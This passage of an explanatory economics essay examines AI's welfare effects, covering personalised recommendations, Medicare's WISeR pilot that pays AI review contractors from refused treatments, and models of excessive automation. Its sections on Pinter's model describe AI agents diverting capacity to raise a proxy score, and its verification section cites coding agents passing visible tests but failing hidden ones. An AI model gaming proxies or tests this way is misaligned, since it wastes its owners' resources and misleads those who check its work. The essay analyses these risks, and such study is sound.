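The most direct evidence comes from shopping. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, by Donnelly and colleagues, uses a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer replaced a uniform list of bestsellers with rankings tailored to each customer. Customers searched more and bought more. The researchers then estimated *consumer surplus*, which is the most that buyers would have paid for their purchases minus what they did pay. They also worked out what the retailer was maximising, and found that the rankings gave some weight to profit but still increased consumer surplus substantially. The gains were uneven, according to Uğurel and Yabe's (2026) summary of the study in *Towards welfare-oriented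 recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, so an average can hide customers who gained little.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) models the choices of two million American Netflix users among about 7,000 films and series. The researchers, most of whom worked for Netflix, estimate that engagement would fall by 12 per cent if Netflix recommended the most popular titles to everyone, by 16 per cent if it recommended titles at random, and by 4 per cent if it went back to the type of algorithm it used a decade earlier.

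These losses are more worrying because the model suggests that Netflix's recommendations work far more by matching people to titles than by mere exposure. Users who get a recommendation are much more likely to watch the title than an average user who doesn't get it. About 51 per cent of this difference exists because they were more inclined to watch it anyway, 42 per cent because a recommendation has a stronger effect on them than on other people, and 7 per cent because of the effect a recommendation would have on anybody. Films with a sizeable but specific audience gain the most from this matching.

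Zielnicki and colleagues decline to put a precise value on this for users. Once someone has subscribed, another episode is free, so watching it doesn't show how much they value it. The shopping study is better evidence of consumer benefit because its customers had to pay for each purchase. A social feed is more like Netflix, since viewing another post is also free, and its posts affect people outside it too. A large benefit from ranking shoes may therefore not carry over to ranking posts.

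The Twitter audit suggests that the benefits and harms of personalisation may come from different posts, so a platform could personalise some posts and show the rest in chronological order. Suppose a user sees 100 posts, 20 of them political. Each non-political post is worth 2 cents to the user if the algorithm chose it and 1.5 cents if it appears in chronological order. Each political post is worth −1 cent if the algorithm chose it and 0 cents if it appears in chronological order.

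| Feed | Non-political posts | Political posts | Total for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm for everything | 160 cents | −20 cents | 140 cents |
| Order of time for everything | 120 cents | 0 | 120 cents |
| Algorithm for non-political posts only | 160 cents | 0 | 160 cents |

Switching the algorithm off completely costs this user 20 cents. That would still be worthwhile for society if each political post the algorithm chose did more than 1 cent of harm to other people. But switching it off only for political posts removes the same harm and leaves the user 40 cents better off than a fully chronological feed would. The platform might still refuse, since the posts worth −1 cent to the user may sell the most advertising.

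## What happens when AI contractors are paid for the spending they prevent?

Money saved is a proxy, just as clicks and ratings are proxies for what users want. Since January 2026, the US government has used it to set the pay of six technology companies that review requests for medical treatment under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. When a company refuses a treatment and the refusal stands, it receives a share of what the treatment would have cost. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031.

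### Low-value care and prior authorisation

Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals a fee for each service, so they earn more by doing more, whether or not the patient benefits. *Low-value care* has little or no clinical benefit, or carries risks that outweigh its benefits. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, set out its plans for the pilot in the *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). The RFA cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion on low-value care in 2022. The width of that range suggests that low-value care is hard to identify.

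One remedy is *prior authorisation*, in which the doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it, and the insurer checks the request against its coverage rules. Private insurers use it widely, including those that run Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Traditional Medicare applied it to less than 1 per cent of spending on doctors' and outpatient services in 2023, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

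Some evidence suggests that prior authorisation reduces waste without hurting patients. CMS reports that Medicare Advantage patients receive 9.2 per cent fewer low-value services than those in traditional Medicare. When CMS introduced prior authorisation for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, an evaluation found no increase in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths. But GAO, Congress's audit office, explains in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) that Medicare's regular claims contractors normally handle such requests, and that CMS pays them according to what their reviews cost. The ambulance evaluation therefore supports prior authorisation in general, but provides little evidence on paying reviewers a share of the savings.

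WISeR applies to more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain, some nerve stimulators, a type of knee surgery for arthritis and, in some regions, skin substitutes for wounds. CMS chose mostly non-emergency treatments with published coverage rules, which the pilot leaves unchanged. A doctor in a pilot state can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and have the contractor review the claim before Medicare pays. The contractor's software can approve a request by itself, but a human clinician must review every refusal. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit as often as needed and ask to discuss the case with a clinician. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway, bill Medicare and appeal when it refuses to pay.

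The main attraction of AI here is speed. CMS cites a Massachusetts insurer whose automated tool could process 88 per cent of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time. Fast approval saves the doctor work and shortens the patient's wait.

### The payment formula

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists four factors that determine what a contractor earns for refusing a request. Together they give

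payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality adjustment.

- The *regional benchmark* is the average amount Medicare spends when a patient in that region has the treatment, including related services on the same bill.
- The *discount* allows for refusals that would have happened anyway. If Medicare's regular contractors used to deny 3 per cent of claims for a treatment as medically unnecessary, CMS reduces the savings by 3 per cent.
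- The *payment rate* is the contractor's share. A legal complaint quoted by Courthouse News puts it at up to 20 per cent.
- The *quality adjustment* lowers the payment if the contractor scores badly on measures such as accuracy and timeliness.

When the doctor has treated the patient first, the actual amount that Medicare refuses to pay replaces the benchmark.

A contractor earns nothing for approving a request. It earns at most one payment within 120 days for refusing the same treatment for the same patient and provider, however many times it refuses. It earns nothing if a later request succeeds, and CMS takes the payment back if the doctor or patient wins an appeal.

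The operator metric is therefore the price of treatments that the contractor refused and Medicare did not later pay for. Like the care management software that used spending as a proxy for need, it leaves out how much the patient would have benefited. All else being equal, refusing a $20,000 operation earns the contractor ten times as much as refusing a $2,000 injection, even if the patient needs the operation and not the injection.

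### An illustrative example

Suppose a treatment costs $2,000, which is also the benchmark. With a 3 per cent discount, a 20 per cent payment rate and no quality penalty, a refusal that is not overturned earns the contractor 2,000 × 0.97 × 0.20 = $388. The other numbers here are invented. The treatment is worth $5,000 to a patient who needs it and $500 to one who does not. An automatic approval costs the contractor $10, and a refusal costs $50 because a clinician must review it.

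Suppose also that doctors overturn half of the wrong denials and nobody overturns a correct one. Each reversal costs the contractor another $50, and the delay costs the patient $400 in pain and lost time. The table compares each decision with what would have happened if Medicare had paid for the treatment without a review. The contractor's fee doesn't affect the social total, because it is a transfer from Medicare.

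| Decision | Contractor's expected gain | Expected social value |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a needless treatment | $338 | $1,450 |
| Refuse a needed treatment | $119 | −$1,775 |
| Approve a needed treatment | −$10 | −$10 |
| Approve a needless treatment | −$10 | −$10 |

The contractor's interest matches society's when a treatment is unnecessary. When a treatment is needed, refusing it rather than approving it leaves the contractor $129 better off and society $1,765 worse off. Approving a needed treatment appears to have no value in the table only because the patient would have had it anyway. Compared with a refusal that stands, approval preserves $3,000 of net benefit, none of which goes to the contractor.

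The payment formula favours refusal when a case is unclear or when someone has to choose how cautious the software should be. This does not mean that contractors refuse needed care on purpose.

### What each safeguard does

CMS says that it designed the payment rules to discourage inappropriate refusals, and the example can show how far each one goes.

The rule that the contractor loses its payment when a denial is reversed has the most direct effect. With no reversals, a wrong denial would earn the contractor $338 instead of $119. But doctors would have to overturn about 79 per cent of wrong denials before the contractor did better by approving. The rule works only when a doctor or patient challenges the decision, and even then the contractor loses only its fee and some staff time, and doesn't pay for the delay.

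A contractor can be paid only once per patient and treatment, so it can't collect $388 three times by refusing the same request three times. It also pays for reviewing each resubmission, which gives it some reason to decide correctly the first time. But it still earns the full amount for a wrong denial that the doctor doesn't challenge.

The quality adjustment is harder to judge. Low scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (2026) by Lena Cohen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for documents about the pilot. A 10 per cent cut would lower the gain from a wrong denial from $119 to about $100. But the adjustment uses an overall annual score, so a bad score reduces everything the contractor earns. A contractor with 10,000 correct denials would lose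 $388,000 and would need about 3,500 wrong denials to make up for it. That is a real deterrent for a contractor with a good score, but the formula cannot further reduce payments to one that already has the lowest score.

CMS can also audit contractors, withhold their payments or expel them from the pilot. The threat of losing several years of income could outweigh everything in the table if CMS detects wrong denials and is willing to act on them.

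Human review should catch some of the software's mistakes, and it makes refusing more expensive than approving. But the reviewing clinicians work for the contractor, and EFF points to research showing that AI recommendations often influence human decisions.

The discount stops Medicare from paying for savings it would have made anyway, but it does not address whether a refusal is right. The formula also does not subtract the cost of whatever treatment the patient has instead. Someone refused a back injection may turn to surgery or painkillers, and Medicare then saves less than the formula implies. This omission is a measurement gap from Medicare's point of view, while the contractor's gain from a wrong denial is a private-social gap.

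### Use of the treatments fell

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. They used Epic Cosmos, a database of health records from more than 300 million patients, to compare monthly use of the targeted treatments in the six pilot states with use in the rest of the country. The data covered the two years before the pilot and its first six months.

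The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that, relative to trends elsewhere, the use of steroid injections for back pain fell by 15 per cent and the use of the other targeted treatments fell by about 20 per cent. There was no significant change in the use of treatments that CMS had planned to include but never did, which suggests that prior authorisation caused the fall.

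This comparison is helpful but not airtight. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the raw changes.

| Treatments | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −7% | +14% |
| Other targeted treatments | −22% | −4% |
| Planned but never included | −2% | +5% |

The treatments that were never included also did worse in the pilot states, by about 7 percentage points. That difference could be due to chance, but it means the effect could be smaller than the headline figures suggest. The effect on Medicare patients could also be larger, because the data may include other patients, who would dilute the result. Levin-Scherz notes that the raw counts are not restricted to people on Medicare, although the University of Minnesota describes the study as covering traditional Medicare patients.

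The effect shrank between the first and second quarters of 2026, with the fall in steroid injections going from about 21 per cent to about 9 per cent and the fall in other treatments from 21 to 18 per cent. Neprash and Barnett think that the new process may have started to run more smoothly, that doctors may have learned how to meet the requirements, or both. Some of the missing treatments may also have been postponed rather than cancelled. Moving an injection from March to May would make the first-quarter fall larger and the second-quarter fall smaller. In Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Barnett questions whether the extra work is justified if it barely changes who gets care.

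Neprash says that they cannot yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary."

### Delays, denials and the contractors' replies

CMS's own letters, which EFF's lawsuit made public, show that the launch went badly. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes the ones CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March 2026.

Contractors were supposed to decide within three days. On 6 February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were still awaiting a decision letter, some after 23 days. Later that month it told Zyter, in Arizona, that the company had sent no decision letters. In Ohio, Innovaccer missed the January deadline for opening its online portal and then an extended deadline, and CMS threatened to withhold payments. In March, CMS told Virtix Health, in Washington, that doctors had received blank or incomplete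 letters, and wrote of "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the rules.

Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter replied that it had joined about a month later than the others and that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical decisions. It said it was meeting its deadlines by 28 February. The released records contain no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer. CMS later required a corrective plan from Virtix for missing the three-day limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

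According to EFF, the records also show that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. These numbers are high, but they don't show how many refusals were wrong. CMS picked these treatments because it suspected that many were unnecessary, and some requests may have failed because of missing paperwork. A high refusal rate would be worrying if doctors later overturned many of the refusals, or if independent clinicians disagreed with them.

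An April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association, which Hanson also describes, gives the clearest account of delays. Hospitals reported waiting four to eight weeks just for approval of procedures they used to complete in about two weeks, and they had hired staff to handle the paperwork. The survey is small, hospitals lose money when Medicare refuses a treatment, and Washington's contractor was one of those in trouble. But CMS also found delays, and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

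Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee allege that contractors often meet the three-day limit by issuing an initial denial, which forces the doctor to resubmit. If so, this is an example of Goodhart's law applying to a safeguard. A contractor earns no fee for a request it quickly denies and later approves, but the denial can still count as an on-time decision.

Profit can't explain all the delays, though. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. A contractor that approves everything earns nothing from refusals. Yet doctors in Ohio complained in March of patients waiting in pain, and one reported waits of more than six weeks for the tracking number that accompanies a decision. These delays look more like the result of a rushed launch than of a contractor refusing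 care for money. Comparing the fall in treatments in Ohio with the fall in the other five states might show how much came from paperwork and how much from refusals.

### The pilot's position in Congress

In May 2026, GAO concluded that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that the government should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. The decision didn't stop the pilot, but it let opponents use a special procedure to try to repeal the notice. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, not to take up the repeal (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

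Some Republicans also oppose the pilot. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or anything like it in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. The law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill could end the pilot. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, and a task force of House Democrats has recommended abolishing the pilot.

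CMS has postponed two of the planned treatments, deep brain stimulation and a type of spinal decompression, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. But an internal plan from June 2025, which EFF released, lists more urgent services that could be added in later years, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. Delaying these services by several weeks would do much more harm than delaying most of the current treatments does.

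### Less waste, less care, or both

The same fall in use could be good or bad for society, depending on which treatments are prevented. Suppose doctors in one area used to give 1,000 treatments a month, of which 600 were needless and 400 were needed, and the pilot cuts the total by 200. Using the costs and benefits from the earlier example, society gains $1,500 for each needless treatment prevented and loses $3,000 for each needed one. The table leaves out the cost of reviews and delays.

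| Needed treatments among the 200 prevented | Spending averted | Change in social value | Needless treatments remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400,000 | +$300,000 | 400 |
| 40 | $400,000 | +$120,000 | 440 |
| 80 | $400,000 | −$60,000 | 480 |

In this example, society loses if more than a third of the prevented treatments were needed. The spending averted is the same in every row, so neither the payment formula nor a study of total use would show which row applies.

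The last row shows what would happen if the pilot prevented treatments at random. The area would have both under-provision and over-provision, because 80 patients would go without care they need while 480 would still receive care they don't. Paperwork could prevent treatments roughly at random if it discourages busy doctors regardless of what their patients need. It could also do better than chance, because doctors may persist for the patients who need treatment most.

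Traditional Medicare pays doctors for treating, while WISeR pays contractors for refusing. These incentives could offset each other and produce the right total number of injections, just as two errors cancelled out at the hospital with the faulty dashboard and gave it the right number of cases. But a correct total would not help a patient who needed an injection and didn't get it.

The evidence so far indicates that the pilot reduced the use of the targeted treatments, at least at first, and that its launch delayed care for some patients. It does not yet show whether the payment rule caused wrong denials or whether AI made decisions better or worse. WISeR introduced prior authorisation, AI review and payment by savings together, so a comparison with other states measures their combined effect. If CMS had paid contractors in some pilot states for the cost of their reviews, as it pays its regular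 contractors, researchers could have begun to isolate the effect of the payment rule.

CMS plans to monitor deaths, hospital admissions and the use of alternatives such as surgery and painkillers. Those figures could reveal some of the harm from refusing needed care, but they would probably miss patients who stay at home in pain.

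## When does the pursuit of private metrics produce too much AI?

A WISeR contractor can earn money from a wrong denial because its payment formula leaves out the patient. Most firms that use AI have a simpler metric, profit, which is also what their owners want. If a firm measures its profit correctly and its AI does exactly what the owners want, the measurement gap is zero. The firm may still use more AI than is efficient if doing so harms other people.

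Economists have described several ways the pursuit of private metrics can produce too much AI. Their arguments are mostly theoretical. The data they cite show that firms are automating work and that some workers are worse off as a result, but not that automating the last of those tasks did society more harm than good.

### When wages exceed the social cost of labour

A firm deciding whether to automate a task compares the cost of AI with the wage, but society should compare it with labour's *social opportunity cost*, the value of what the worker would otherwise do with the time. The economist Daron Acemoglu points out that imperfections in the labour market can push the wage above this value. For example, a strong union might raise wages, or an employer might pay above the going rate to discourage slacking.

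Let c be the cost of doing a task with AI, w the wage and v the social opportunity cost of the worker's time. The firm automates when c < w, but automation is efficient only when c < v. There is too much automation whenever

v < c < w.

Suppose the wage is $30 an hour, the worker's next-best use of the time is worth $22, and AI does the same work for $26. The firm saves $4 an hour by automating and the worker loses $8, so society loses $4. This net loss arises because the AI costs $4 an hour more than the worker's time is worth elsewhere.

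The result depends on the wage staying at $30. At any wage between $22 and $26, both the worker and the firm would be better off if the worker kept the job. A large enough fall in the price of AI would also remove the waste. If AI cost $15 an hour, automating the task would create a net gain of $7, although the worker would still lose $8. However, cheaper AI may also make it profitable for firms to automate harder tasks at a net loss to society.

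Acemoglu applies the same reasoning to AI that monitors workers. If closer monitoring lets an employer pay less without producing more, it uses real resources to move money from workers to the employer.

As evidence, Acemoglu cites research he did with colleagues, which found that the growth of AI in the United States from 2016 was directed at automation and affected workers much as earlier automation had. That work predates today's language models. It supports the idea that firms use AI to replace labour, but testing whether they use too much would also require comparing the cost of the AI with the value of the displaced workers' time.

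### When displaced workers are also customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a cost that AI layoffs impose on rival firms. People who lose their jobs to AI have less to spend, and some of the money they no longer spend would have gone to their former employer's competitors.

Their model has N identical firms, each of which automates its easiest tasks first. Automating one more task saves the firm s in labour costs. It also brings an integration cost of ka, which rises with the share of tasks already automated, a. The displaced worker's lower spending costs the whole sector ℓ in sales, but the firm bears only its own share, ℓ/N. It therefore automates until ka = s − ℓ/N. If the firms chose together to maximise their combined profit, they would count all the lost sales and stop at ka = s − ℓ. When both choices lie between no automation and full automation,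 the excess is

ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k.

Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so s is $70. Displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income and would have spent half of the $70 they don't recover on the sector's products, so ℓ is $35. The integration cost rises by $1 with each percentage point of automation. The paper uses these proportions for illustration.

| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Rise in profit per original job |
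|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6.1 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4.6 |
| 7 | 65% | $1.6 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 |

A single firm automates only up to the level that maximises the sector's profit. With very many firms, each automates twice as much as the single firm would, and none ends up more profitable than before AI arrived. A firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do, so it would automate just as much even if it foresaw this outcome, and it would gain by breaking a non-binding promise to hold back.

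The excess disappears if displaced workers recover all their lost income. If they move to better-paid jobs, each firm's automation brings its rivals extra customers, and firms automate too little. If the workers' incomes rose to 120 per cent of their old level, the seven firms would automate 71 per cent of tasks, but 80 per cent would maximise their joint profit. Spending by firms' owners also reduces the excess. If the owners spent half their profits on the sector's products, seven firms would behave like four and automate 61 per cent of tasks instead of 65 per cent.

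Wages are fixed in the model, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that falling wages would not close the gap. Lower wages would make automation less attractive, but each firm would still ignore most of the sales its rivals lose when it automates.

The model's measure of loss is a more serious problem. In the basic version, AI and workers produce the same amount, so the sector's output never falls. Lower spending only lowers the price, so buyers gain what sellers lose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede a similar point about a version in which AI produces more than workers do: because their welfare measure adds up money incomes, it understates what people gain from lower prices.

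If everyone's gains and losses count equally, the price cut is a transfer and doesn't change the total. The total then depends on whether the AI costs more than the displaced worker's time was worth, which is Acemoglu's test again. Lost demand would also be a social loss if it left people and equipment idle across the economy, but the model doesn't include that. The model gives good reason to think that firms may automate more than is best for their combined profit, but much less reason to think that they automate more than is best for everyone.

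The paper cites the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and whose chief executive said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. It also reports that more than 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, and that employers named AI as a main reason in over half the cases. Layoffs alone are just as consistent with efficient automation as with excessive automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for mass layoffs that coincide with falling profits, perhaps in customer support, software services or banks' back offices. They say that displacement has not yet reached the scale and speed at which this pattern should appear.

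### When society loses skills that users undervalue

An employee who asks AI for a diagnosis gets an answer quickly but misses some practice at diagnosing problems. Colleagues may lose too, because people who work through hard problems can mentor others and leave a record of what they tried. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models this loss as a decline in *adaptive capacity*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems after circumstances change. The decline can go unnoticed while the work stays familiar.

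Let a be the intensity of AI use, B(a) its net benefit today, and H(z) the future value of adaptive capacity z. The user and society maximise

- B(a) + βᵤ H(z) for the user, and
- B(a) + βₛ H(z) for society,

where βᵤ is smaller than βₛ because the user ignores some of the benefit to others. If more AI lowers z, the user stops at a higher level of use than society would choose. The two levels coincide if the user takes the full future value into account. If AI instead gives people more practice, for example by offering rival hypotheses for them to test, the excess disappears. Battu therefore puts more weight on the way people work with AI than on how much they use it.

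The model also allows a sudden collapse. Capacity grows through exploratory work, such as diagnosing problems and testing alternatives, and declines without it. Growth is faster when there is already some skill to build on. With the paper's illustrative numbers, exploration x falls with AI use as x = 0.85 − 0.6a, and capacity changes at the rate

4xz²(1 − z) − (1 − x)z.

Starting from a highly skilled workforce, capacity settles where this rate is zero.

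| Intensity of AI use | Capacity in the long run (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Above 0.583 | 0 |

A small increase near 0.58 causes a complete loss of capacity. If capacity falls far enough, even withdrawing the AI completely won't restore it, because too little skill remains for people to learn from one another. With these numbers, that happens only when capacity is below about 0.05, so an organisation that noticed the decline early would have plenty of time to recover. The argument that users adopt too much AI requires only a loss of skill that they undervalue, not a collapse.

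*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a related problem, the "missing junior loop". Junior staff often become experts by doing routine work. A firm that automates this work saves their wages but leaves the whole industry with fewer experts later. Each firm has some reason to leave the training to others, since a trained employee can move to a competitor.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, like Catalini and colleagues, cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that demand for entry-level workers had fallen in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the beginning of the missing junior loop, but it doesn't show that fewer experts will emerge, because people may learn in other ways, including through simulations built with AI. Battu cites studies in which outside help improved people's immediate performance but weakened their memory, effort or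 independent learning. The model includes no estimates of βᵤ or βₛ, and its curves are illustrations. A useful test would be to take away people's AI and give them an unfamiliar problem. Battu predicts that heavy users would do worse on it, even if they had been more productive on familiar work.

### When AI agents divert part of their capacity

In all of these models, the AI does what its owner wants. Pinter drops this assumption and asks how much AI a firm would buy if it knew that its agents would use some of their computing capacity to raise a proxy score.

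An agent with capacity A, of which it diverts b, maximises

m × Π(A − b) + f(b).

Π is the firm's profit from the capacity that remains useful, and f is the proxy score, which rises more slowly as the agent diverts more capacity. m is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep, given the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy. The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would reduce the profit term by as much as it would raise the proxy score.

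Market prices restrain diversion. If agents everywhere divert more, less useful AI remains and firms want fewer workers to work with it. Wages fall, which makes the remaining useful AI more profitable. Since the agent's objective includes profit, the agent then has a stronger incentive to return capacity to useful work.

Shared risk weakens this restraint. In the model, more diversion makes a common loss more likely, perhaps because one firm's agents damage systems that others use. This risk lowers expected profit but leaves the proxy score unchanged, so useful work has less weight in the agent's objective and diversion increases. This feedback would disappear if a common loss reduced the score by the same proportion as profit.

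The two forces can produce more than one stable outcome. In an example where a common loss destroys 99 per cent of output, agents with the same objectives may divert either about 3 per cent of capacity or about 87 per cent. A third equilibrium, at 35 per cent, is unstable. Profits look safe and useful work is worthwhile only when everyone expects little diversion.

Pinter then lets the firms' owners choose how much AI capacity to install. Each owner anticipates what its own agent will do but takes wages and the risk of a common loss as given. When all owners expand together, they impose three costs that none of them counts:

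- Wages rise, so useful AI becomes less profitable and agents divert more.
- A common loss becomes more likely, which makes useful work less attractive and increases diversion again.
- People face a greater chance of losing part of what the economy produces.

Under the model's assumptions, a small coordinated cut in capacity raises welfare. This requires that agents divert some capacity and that the feedback from risk is weak enough that a small rise in diversion doesn't keep growing. In the paper's numerical example, owners install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best.

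If owners could prevent diversion, all three costs would disappear and the private choice would be efficient. If owners instead hire workers before the agents allocate capacity, they have a reason to hire more people, and the uncounted wage effect disappears. Even then, investment remains excessive because of the common risk.

### How a second sector can reverse the result

Pinter's conclusion changes when the economy has two sectors, such as software and devices, and the final product needs both. More AI capacity in the device sector produces more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Useful work in the software sector then pays better, so agents there divert less.

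In Pinter's numerical example, software agents divert 61 per cent of their capacity and device agents divert 0.25 per cent. Extra capacity affects the two sectors very differently.

| Sector that expands | Change in total diversion per extra unit | Change in welfare per extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| Software | +0.634 | −0.066 |
| Devices | −0.021 | +0.011 |

Software firms install too much AI and device firms install too little. The owner of a device firm doesn't count the useful work that the firm's investment encourages in software firms. A charge on AI capacity would raise welfare if it applied only to software firms and lower it if it applied only to device firms.

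About 94 per cent of the welfare gain from expanding device capacity comes from this price effect, and the rest comes from lower risk. Pinter also tried 27 combinations of the weights that agents in the two sectors place on their proxy scores. A small expansion of the device sector raised welfare in 25 of them, but reduced total diversion in only 14. In the other 11 cases where welfare rose, the benefit from prices outweighed the additional risk, so a regulator that looked only at diversion would misjudge the expansion.

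The reversal depends on buyers needing both products. If they can easily substitute devices for software, the price of software rises less, and the higher wages that come with expansion matter more. With the labour share used in the example, expanding one sector cannot reduce total diversion if the elasticity of substitution is 3.5 or higher. At an elasticity of 3.5, a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of software raises the ratio of devices to software that buyers choose by about 3.5 per cent.

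None of the parameters comes from measurements of real firms. To estimate realistic values, Pinter asked four language models to assess a hypothetical group of 10,000 software firms over one year, collecting twelve sets of answers. Their central values imply that agents divert between 1 and 6.6 per cent of capacity and that a common loss has a probability of 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. The feedback from shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. In two of the more pessimistic scenarios, the probability of a common loss is much higher, at about 68 and 83 per cent. Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory, and language models' opinions cannot replace data on how agents use computing capacity.

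### When machines can measure a result that people cannot check

The owners in Pinter's model can pay for verification. Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of verification will increasingly decide where AI does harm. A firm automates a task when AI is cheaper than a worker, and AI gets cheaper as computing power and data accumulate. Progress is fastest on tasks with results that a machine can measure and learn from. A person must also be able to check the result, and the cost of checking depends on

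wage × delay before errors appear / checker's experience.

A programmer finds out within seconds whether code runs, but may need years to learn whether it is secure. Tasks fall into four groups, depending on how long each of these checks takes.

| | People can afford to check the result | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a worker | Safe automation | "Runaway risk" |
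| AI is not cheaper than a worker | Work that people do and can check | Work that relies on judgement no one can readily check |

The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people minus the share that people can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues predict that it will widen because computing power grows faster than human expertise. But the gap is an imperfect measure of risk. Suppose AI is cheaper on 60 of 100 tasks and people can afford to check 60, but only 40 tasks are in both groups. The gap is zero, yet firms may still run AI unchecked on the 20 tasks where it is cheaper but people can't afford to check it. Catalini and colleagues recognise this and treat such unchecked tasks as the source of danger.

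A profit-maximising firm may use AI that it can't afford to check if it pays for only part of the damage the AI causes. Suppose AI saves the firm $100 on a job, and a check that catches every failure costs $200, more than the AI saves. Without the check, the AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50,000 of damage, of which the firm would pay a tenth. The expected damage is $500, but the firm's share is $50, which is less than it saves by using the AI.

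| Choice | Firm's expected gain | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use AI | $0 | $0 |
| Use AI and check it | −$100 | −$100 |
| Use AI without checking | $50 | −$400 |

The firm uses the AI unchecked, although society would be better off without it. If the check cost only $60, both the firm and society would gain $40 from using AI with the check. The firm would still skip the check to gain $50. Using AI would then be efficient and the only problem would be the lack of checking, so cutting back on AI would be the wrong response. If the firm had to pay for all the damage, it would make the efficient choice in both cases.

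The history of adoption gives mixed support to the idea that automation spreads wherever results can be measured. Catalini and colleagues note that early commercial AI was concentrated in chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. This suggests that difficulty in checking results held adoption back, so the claim that competition will overcome this restraint for longer and riskier tasks is a prediction. In the SpecBench experiments, coding agents often passed the tests they could see but failed hidden ones, which supports part of the argument.

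The prediction that people's ability to check will fall behind is also partly built into the definitions. Catalini and colleagues reclassify a check as work that machines can do once it becomes measurable, as with a software test, so the checking that remains needs human judgement by definition. Better automated tests could greatly reduce the amount of such checking. Catalini and colleagues reply that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. This is a reasonable worry, but it depends on how closely the two systems' errors match.

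### Lower prices and new tasks

Many economists would object that these models focus too much on the losses from automation. Automation lowers costs, and competition leads firms to pass much of the saving on to customers. It has also tended to create new tasks and occupations for people. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this the *reinstatement effect*, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that it tended to stabilise the labour market in the past.

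If these benefits are large enough, AI will make society better off overall, but people can still overuse it. The hospital, for example, gained $2,000 a day from a tool and would have gained $2,450 by using it less. In one of Pinter's illustrations, the share of tasks that need human labour falls from 65 to 55 per cent while AI capacity stays fixed. Output rises by about 5 per cent and wages fall by about 11 per cent, but neither figure shows whether the last few tasks were worth automating.

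New tasks can still remove some of the excess, because they raise the value of displaced workers' time. In the example with a $30 wage, AI at $26 an hour was wasteful because the worker's next-best option was worth $22. If new tasks raised the value of that option to $27, automating the old job would be efficient. In the layoff model, better jobs for displaced workers shrink the loss of customers and can turn it into a gain. Lower prices also weaken that model's case that firms automate too much, because the revenue sellers lose goes to buyers through those lower prices.

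The same benefits do much less to address the concerns about skills and unchecked AI. A customer who pays less for software still bears part of the damage if it fails, and people in new jobs don't automatically learn the skills that the old jobs taught.

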